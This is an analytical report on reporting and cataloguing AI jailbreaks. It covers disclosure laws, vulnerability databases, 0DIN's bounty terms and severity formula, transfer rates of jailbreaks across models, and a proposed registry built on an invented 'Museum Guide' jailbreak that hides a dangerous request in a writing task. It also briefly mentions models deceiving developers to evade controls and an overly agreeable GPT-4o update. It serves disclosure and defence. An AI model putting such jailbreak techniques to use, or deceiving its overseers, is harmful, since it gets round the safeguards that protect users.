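Another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The law would clearly cover an exploited flaw in a desktop coding agent, like the one in OpenAI's Codex app. It mostly leaves out standalone online services, so a hosted chatbot with no accompanying product would often not be covered.

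Neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act routinely makes individual reports public. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to creating a public registry because ENISA can, with the manufacturer's agreement, add a reported vulnerability to the European Vulnerability Database once the vulnerability is publicly known and a fix is available.

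### European vulnerability databases

ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. It assigns its own EUVD numbers but draws heavily on CVE and other existing sources, so it has the same gaps in AI coverage as CVE. A jailbreak without a CVE ID, for example, is unlikely to appear there. The database's main benefit for AI products is that Europe would still have a working list if the American CVE list lost its funding.

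GCVE, an initiative started by the Luxembourg centre CIRCL, lets each participating organisation issue identifiers without asking a central body. Each organisation has its own number, and CVE Records keep their numbers with the prefix GCVE-0. In principle, an organisation that studies AI could join and number jailbreaks under its own definition. Two organisations could then easily give the same jailbreak different identifiers, and someone would have to match the entries.

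GCVE has also addressed a problem raised by the false SQLite records. Under a rule from GCVE (2026), publishers can mark whether AI assisted with, substantially changed or generated the text of a record, and whether a person reviewed none, part or all of it. The mark can apply to a single field, such as the severity score. A report about an AI flaw gets no mark if a person wrote it unaided, because the mark covers only how the record was written. The rule is optional, and whoever invented the SQLite bugs probably would not have disclosed using AI. The mark is more useful when publishers are honest, because a program could then hold back a score that no person had checked.

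### Compulsory reports in California and China

Unlike the voluntary federal channels, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and aimed at catastrophes, but it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents.

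Chinese rules from 2021 require suppliers of network products, including software, to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish the details before a fix exists, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the supplier. A researcher in Shanghai who found a bug in an American agent toolkit could therefore tell its maker but not CERT/CC. It is unclear whether a model's tendency to follow jailbreaks would count as a product vulnerability.

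The Chinese rules also show a risk of compulsory early reporting. A government learns of flaws before most users can protect themselves, and could use those flaws to break into systems. The EU's 24-hour warnings carry some of the same risk, though they cover only flaws that attackers are already using.

### What outsiders can learn

| Channel | Must companies report? | Who receives the reports | What the public gets |
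| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISA's playbook | No | CISA and the partners the sender allows | Any alerts that CISA decides to publish |
| CERT/CC | No | CERT/CC and affected suppliers | A numbered note in many cases |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | No | MITRE, then trusted members without names | No routine reports |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Participating developers | General updates and some guidance |
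| EU AI Act | Yes, for serious incidents | National authorities or the AI Office | No routine reports |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | National response teams and ENISA | A database entry after a fix, in some cases |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, for critical safety incidents | The state's emergency office | A yearly summary from 2027 |

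There are good reasons for keeping some of this information secret. A jailbreak is usually a piece of text, so anyone who reads it can use it immediately, while developers may need weeks of training to make it less effective. The Frontier Model Forum also holds test material that it considers too sensitive to publish. Companies would probably share less if any report could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

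Reports shared in secret can still be stolen from wherever the recipients store them. Moussouris called a central collection of unpatched vulnerabilities "a juicy target for adversaries". When Gold Eagle launched, the government hadn't said how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A store of working jailbreaks for several companies' models would attract adversaries for the same reason, and the companies couldn't make it harmless by releasing a patch.

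Secrecy mainly harms people outside the group. A hospital choosing a chatbot can't find out that three developers have discussed a jailbreak for it. A small developer may spend months on a problem that the larger ones have already solved. Academics can't check whether the companies' fixes work, and the person who found the flaw may never hear what happened to it.

For ordinary software, coordinated disclosure handles this conflict with a time limit. Recent guidance from CISA, the National Security Agency and their Japanese and Dutch counterparts supports this approach. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that the agencies advise suppliers against blanket secrecy agreements with researchers. They also suggest that suppliers state how long an embargo will last and promise not to use hacking laws against people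 who act in good faith.

A time limit is harder to set for a jailbreak that no one can fully fix, but only the prompt has to stay secret for long. A channel could publish a short entry with an identifying number, the kind of flaw, the models and dates tested, and the attack success rate before and after the repair. A hospital using the model would learn what it needs, and an attacker would learn only that some prompt exists, which they could have assumed. The entry would embarrass a developer whose repair had barely worked, so a voluntary group is unlikely to publish one unless its members agree in advance to publish such entries.

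Public notices are most important for downloadable models. A company that hosts its model can act on a confidential warning and protect all its users at once. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer often doesn't know who they are and can reach them only through a public notice.

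## One jailbreak under six kinds of identifier

Anyone who gives a jailbreak a public number has to decide what the number refers to. An invented example shows why this choice matters. A prompt called Museum Guide presents a request for dangerous instructions as part of a harmless writing task. It works on models from three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Each developer has two model versions in use, and other companies have built eight products on these six versions. Researchers know of 12 wordings that work, and two people have used the jailbreak to cause harm.

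A registry could give a number to any of six things:

| What gets the number | In the example | How many | Closest existing list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact prompt | One wording of Museum Guide | 12 | Test prompts in a scanner such as garak |
| Technique | Hiding the request in a writing task | 1 | ATLAS, or the named tactics of Mozilla's 0DIN |
| Behaviour of a model version under stated settings | Alder's September model gives the instructions in 9% of attempts | 6 | AVID's scan reports |
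| Product | A homework app that uses Alder's model | 8 | CVE |
| Weakness type | Models miss a forbidden request in an unfamiliar form | 1 | CWE, though its prompt-injection type may not cover jailbreaks |
| Incident | A user gets the instructions from the app and injures someone | 2 | AI Incident Database |

People use identifiers to spot duplicate reports, find out whether a flaw affects them, confirm a fix, rate severity and count flaws. None of the six kinds of identifier works well for all of these tasks.

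### Twelve wordings of one jailbreak

If each exact prompt gets its own number, a program can spot a duplicate instantly by comparing the text. But changing one word produces a new number, so Museum Guide looks like 12 jailbreaks. Numbering by weakness type would group Museum Guide with hundreds of unrelated jailbreaks. Numbering by technique gives about the right level of detail, although someone has to judge whether a new wording is a variation or a new technique.

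Programmes that pay for jailbreaks already tend to describe them as techniques. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as a "generalized technique" that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the user asks. Mozilla's 0DIN names each jailbreak after its tactic, as in *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Essay Title" Tactic*. That entry has a 32-character identifier beginning with 0c734bf2 and lists seven models from six developers.

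0DIN also gives its reports short tags. The example in 0DIN's *Overview Tab*, 0x8CCD7F81, matches the first eight characters of the identifier for the "Placeholder Injection" jailbreak. Reports also have labels for category, strategy and technique. The "Essay Title" entry has two sets of these labels, so they help people find related jailbreaks but can't uniquely identify one.

0DIN's jailbreaks also appear under other identifiers. 0DIN lists "Incremental Table Completion" under an identifier beginning with 0d1e2015, and AVID (2026) lists it as AVID-2026-R0061. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a software package that includes a test with the same name. Readers can match the three because they all use 0DIN's name for the tactic.

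Under 0DIN's terms, two people who report the same jailbreak of medium or higher severity within seven days split the reward. For low-severity jailbreaks, the first person to report gets the full amount, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. The terms don't specify how 0DIN decides whether two reports describe the same jailbreak.

Outsiders can't easily check for duplicates. In an undated copy of 0DIN's *Public Disclosures*, 92 entries were public and 790 were hidden. 0DIN publishes a jailbreak only after deciding that it "no longer materially impacts mainstream models". This is a sensible precaution, but a researcher may spend a week on a jailbreak that 0DIN already has.

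The CVE rule, which counts flaws separately if they can be fixed separately, would help only after Alder had tried a fix. If Alder retrained its model on six of the 12 wordings and two of the other six still worked, a registry could give those two a number of their own.

### Whether it works on another model

Birch's customers can't tell from the technique's number whether their model is vulnerable. Recent research shows that jailbreaks often work on models they weren't written for, but their success varies widely.

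*JailBound* (2026) describes attacks that researchers prepared on a downloadable Qwen model and then tried, unchanged, on other models. The attacks succeeded in 20.8% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41.2% on a small Llama model. These are averages over many attacks, so they don't show how often any one prompt works when repeated.

*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that the most transferable method succeeded about 43% of the time on models other than the one it targeted. Several methods did better, on average, on these other models than on the original target. A record that named only Alder, because someone tested it first, could therefore leave out the model most at risk.

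In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each combination from each of 20 downloadable models, more than two million in all. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both represented the same harmless prompts as close to one another. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other.

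Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers. Jailbreaks prepared on the imitator after this training worked better on the original than those prepared on it before. This is stronger evidence that similar models share a cause of failure than the correlation is, although the researchers tried only three pairs. It also suggests that if Museum Guide works on Cedar's downloadable model, testers should turn first to the models that other people have derived from it.

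They would still have to run the tests. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports gaps of about 80 to 89 percentage points between models facing the same family of attacks. The attacks may therefore succeed about 80% of the time or more on one model and about 20% or less on another. Cisco sells AI security products, but gaps this large are a good reason not to assume that a technique affects every model equally.

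### The same name for a changing model

Users usually know which product they have, so a product number is the easiest for them to look up. But the homework app's owner could switch from Alder's model to Birch's without changing the app's version number. Naming the model version is more precise, if the name always refers to the same thing.

A hosted model's name often doesn't identify one fixed model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of deepseek-chat, a name that pointed to different models through ten documented releases in 19 months. The paper examined nine developers, all of which offered dated or otherwise versioned names. Only two flagged safety-relevant changes to existing models in their release notes. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in the developer's published safety tests. None of the seven that also ran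 a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

Their study measures only what developers disclose. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives some evidence of how often models change. It checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months, requesting one token (a word or part of a word) from each and recording the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services, and 34 of the 37 affected models with downloadable weights. So downloadable weights don't guarantee that a model stays the same for customers who use it through a hosting company.

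Even a model name that includes a date may not be enough to identify the system that answered. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 of the codes OpenAI uses to identify the configuration behind an answer. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different codes, including the four names that contained a date. A new code may reflect different hardware or serving software, so these results don't show that the models behaved differently.

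Other tests do show changes in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Ristea and Mavroudis also point to April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days but called the model GPT-4o throughout.

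For a downloadable model, a record can include a hash of the weights. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hosting company Replicate already identifies each model it runs by a hash and keeps old versions available. For other hosted models, an outsider can usually record only the model's name, the dates of the test and how they reached the model. A developer could identify the model more reliably by running it on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis think this would work but would be expensive and need the developer's cooperation.

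### 18 successes in 200 attempts

Suppose a tester sends one wording of Museum Guide to Alder's September model 200 times and gets the dangerous instructions 18 times. The attack success rate is 9%, but another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

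Here *p* is the observed rate (0.09), *n* is the number of attempts (200), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 5.8% to 13.8%. If many testers repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Suppose Alder repeats the test and gets ten successes in 200, or 5%. If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence that the tester exaggerated. If Alder made only 20 attempts, it would have a 15% chance of seeing no successes even with a true rate of 9%. A registry that closed reports as "not reproducible" after 20 failed attempts would therefore reject a fair number of real jailbreaks.

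These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the conditions stay the same. One important condition is temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each word. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small downloadable models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different results across runs, such as a refusal in one and a full answer in another.

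Results changed for 5% to 12% of the requests even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely word and should in theory give the same answer every time. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny rounding differences in the computer's calculations and partly to the AI judge that sorted the answers. Two AI judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both assessed, so testers who use different judges can get different rates from the same answers.

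Consistency also varied with the subject of the request. One of the models gave inconsistent responses to 89% of the requests involving copyright and to none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen used requests without jailbreaks, so the percentages may not apply to Museum Guide, and larger models may be more consistent. Even so, a figure of 9% means little without the temperature and the judge's rule for what counts as a success.

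### No successes after the fix

Suppose Alder retrains its model, and the tester's next 200 attempts all fail. The observed rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. To estimate how much higher it could be, the tester can find the rate at which 200 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 1.5%. The true rate is therefore probably below 1.5%, a clear improvement on 9%, but the test doesn't show that the jailbreak has stopped working.

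Even at a 1% success rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit down from 1.5% to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate. If it misclassified 2% of refusals as dangerous answers, it would count about four successes in 200 attempts even if the model refused every time.

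The tester should also try new wordings, because Alder may have trained the model to recognise only the old ones. Suppose the tester tries 20 new wordings ten times each and gets six successes, all from the same two wordings. The overall rate is 3%, but those two wordings worked in six of 20 attempts, or 30%, which is the rate that matters to an attacker who finds one of them. An identifier that covered only the exact prompt would be marked as fixed, even though these two wordings still work.

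0DIN has made some retesting easier. According to Thal, it released ready-made tests for garak and PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for testing AI models, using jailbreaks it had already disclosed. A company can run these tests after every update to see whether an old jailbreak has started working again. However, developers can train their models on these public prompts, so passing the tests becomes weaker evidence over time.

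Sometimes it is better to retest the product than the model. If the homework app's owner adds a filter that catches Museum Guide, students using the app are safer even though Alder's model hasn't changed. Anyone who reaches the model another way can still use the jailbreak. A flaw can therefore be fixed in the app but not in the model, and using a single identifier for both would hide that difference.

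### How 0DIN scores a jailbreak

0DIN built a severity score for jailbreaks that it compares to CVSS. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects, and *BM* is the share of tested models it affects. *RT* is the share of forbidden subjects, such as illegal drugs or copyrighted text, for which it works. *FD* measures the quality of the answers, since vague or wrong instructions are less dangerous than accurate ones.

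Suppose 0DIN tests Museum Guide on 15 models from six developers, and it works on one model from each of three developers. It also works for two of four subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%. The score is 10 × (0.125 + 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.24), or 5.45 out of 10.

The formula has no term for how often the jailbreak works, and 0DIN's description leaves unclear whether the average answer quality includes refusals. If it excludes them, Museum Guide could get 5.45 whether it succeeded in 9% of attempts or 90%. If it counts each refusal as zero, a 9% success rate would reduce the average quality to about 7% and the score to 3.3.

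Leaving the rate out is fairly reasonable, because the difference between 9% and 90% matters little to someone who can keep trying. At 9% per attempt, someone who tries 25 times has about a 91% chance of success. The rate matters more if the developer blocks accounts after a few attempts, or if the attacker has only one chance, as with a malicious email to an AI assistant.

Angell and colleagues distinguish these situations by calculating both the average and the best score of ten answers. One perfect answer and nine refusals would give an average of 0.1 and a best score of 1. A registry could publish both scores and let readers choose the one that fits their risk.

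The public "Essay Title" entry gives each of seven models a test score between 45 and 86. The score measures how much forbidden detail the answer contained, not how often the jailbreak worked. The entry lists the temperature for six of the models but no number of attempts. 0DIN advertises "reproducibility scores" to paying customers, so it may have this information and leave it out of the public version.

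A jailbreak can look widespread partly because several of the tested models are easy to jailbreak. 0DIN doesn't accept a jailbreak that works only on Grok, Mistral's models or Cohere's Command R, because it considers them too prone to breaking their own rules. Four of the seven models in the "Essay Title" entry come from that group.

0DIN rates "Essay Title" as "Low" severity but puts its social impact at Level 3, "Significant Risk". 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* also includes several "Low" entries with the maximum test score of 100. The ratings measure different things, and the severity label helps determine the reward, which is generally up to $500 for "Low". But a company that saw only the "Low" label could reasonably conclude that the jailbreak produces nothing dangerous.

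A score for a technique also can't reflect the product it is used on, so the owner of an agent that can delete files would need a separate rating.

### One, two, six, eight or twelve

Museum Guide adds one, two, six, eight or 12 to a registry's total, depending on the unit counted. All of these counts are accurate, but they measure different things. The number of techniques roughly indicates how many methods defenders have to understand. The number of model versions shows how much testing they have to do. The number of incidents comes closest to measuring harm, although it misses unreported cases.

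Confusing these counts could make a trend look falsely alarming or reassuring. If Birch released ten small variants of its model, the number of affected versions could rise by ten without anyone inventing a new jailbreak. If a registry switched from numbering prompts to numbering techniques, its total could fall sharply even though every model stayed just as vulnerable.

Titles are also unreliable for counting. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Plagiarism Detection" Tactic* lists only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but someone counting by title would class it as a jailbreak of several models.

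The table compares how useful each kind of number would be for Museum Guide.

| Number for | Spotting duplicates | Telling users if they are affected | Confirming a fix | Rating severity | Counting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact prompt | Identical text only | Poor | Good for one wording | Poor | Counts every rewording |
| Technique | Good, with some judgement | Poor | Poor | Shows how widely it works | Good for methods |
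| Model version's behaviour | Only within one version | Good if the version is known | Good | Shows the success rate | Good for affected versions |
| Product | Poor | Good | Good if the product has its own safeguard | Shows what the attacker can reach | Good for affected products |
| Weakness type | Too broad | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good for broad trends |
| Incident | Only for the same event | Only those involved | Poor | Shows actual harm | Good for known harm |

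If a registry could number only one thing, numbering the technique would be best for finding earlier reports, but numbering the model version's behaviour would be better for almost everything a customer needs. It would be hard to get a CVE entry for that behaviour, partly because Museum Guide would fail NVIDIA's test, which requires a flaw to be unique to one model.

### A record that links several units

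A registry doesn't have to choose only one. It could give the technique a lasting number and attach test results, products and incidents to it. AVID's original split between vulnerabilities and reports could have worked this way. An invented record for Museum Guide might look like this:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Shared number and name | JB-0417, Museum Guide |
| Status | Confirmed by an outside tester |
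| Technique | Link to the jailbreak entry in ATLAS |
| Weakness type | None that clearly fits |
| Prompts | 12 wordings, which the coordinator keeps private, with a public hash of each |
| Alder, hosted, 3 September | 18 successes in 200 (95% interval 5.8% to 13.8%) |
| Alder, hosted, 10 October, after retraining | 0 successes in 200 (probably below 1.5%) |
| Birch, hosted, 5 September | 62 successes in 200 (25.0% to 37.7%) |
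| Cedar, downloadable, hash of weights | 5 successes in 200 (1.1% to 5.7%) |
| Products | Homework app, which has used its own filter since 20 September |
| Incidents | Links to two entries in the AI Incident Database |

The hashes would let someone who had found one of the 12 wordings recognise it without the registry publishing the prompt. They wouldn't match reworded versions, so the coordinator would have to compare those privately. Each result would also need the temperature, the request and the judge's rule, which the table leaves out to save space.

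A customer of Birch could see from this record that Birch's model was the most vulnerable of those tested. A customer of Alder could see that retraining had helped, and when someone had last checked. If another tester found that two wordings still worked on Alder's model, the coordinator could give those wordings a new number and link it to JB-0417. The old number should stay in place so that people who cited it can follow the link.

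Much of the record could start blank, with the status "unconfirmed", until testers added rates. FLARE-AI's report format, which Longpre and colleagues designed to be compatible with CVE and CWE, could carry some of this information between registries.

### What the record would cost

The obvious objection is that keeping such records up to date would take too much testing. Testing 12 wordings 200 times each on six model versions takes 14,400 answers. Thal writes that people submit hundreds of vulnerabilities to 0DIN each month. If 300 of them were jailbreaks that needed as much testing as Museum Guide, testing them would take about 4.3 million answers a month. Testers would also have to repeat some of this work whenever a developer changed a model, and they often wouldn't know that it had changed.

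Computers can do much of this work, and 0DIN's scanner already runs more than 450 tests on a schedule. A coordinator could also start by trying one wording 20 times on each of the six versions, which takes only 120 answers. If every attempt on a version fails, the coordinator should record "no successes in 20" instead of "unaffected", because a jailbreak that works 9% of the time has a 15% chance of failing all 20 attempts. The coordinator could save the longer tests for jailbreaks that worked or could do serious harm.

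Larsen recommends even fewer attempts: one at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten when combining results from several temperatures. That may be enough to find out how a small model usually responds to a request. It is far too few to detect a jailbreak that works 1% of the time, so a registry couldn't use these sample sizes to confirm a fix.

People's time is harder to save because somebody has to decide whether to group two wordings together, and somebody with the right expertise has to check whether supposedly dangerous instructions would work. A program can easily count confident nonsense as a success. Contracts may also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that restricted performance comparisons or competing uses in ways that could discourage outside testing.

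Longpre and colleagues also warn that machine-readable reports may favour large organisations, which have the resources to connect their systems to them. A small company with one released model might have nobody to update its entries. Old results would then make the model look less safe than it was, or safer if a later version had become easier to jailbreak. Showing the test date prominently and marking results as out of date after a few months would help.

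These costs are a convincing argument against a full record for every jailbreak, but a much weaker one against linking the records that already exist. A jailbreak registry could be as minimal as the early CVE list, keeping only a number, a name and links for each jailbreak, while AVID, 0DIN and the developers kept their own test results. Someone would still have to correct bad links and settle disputes about duplicates, but they wouldn't have to test every model.
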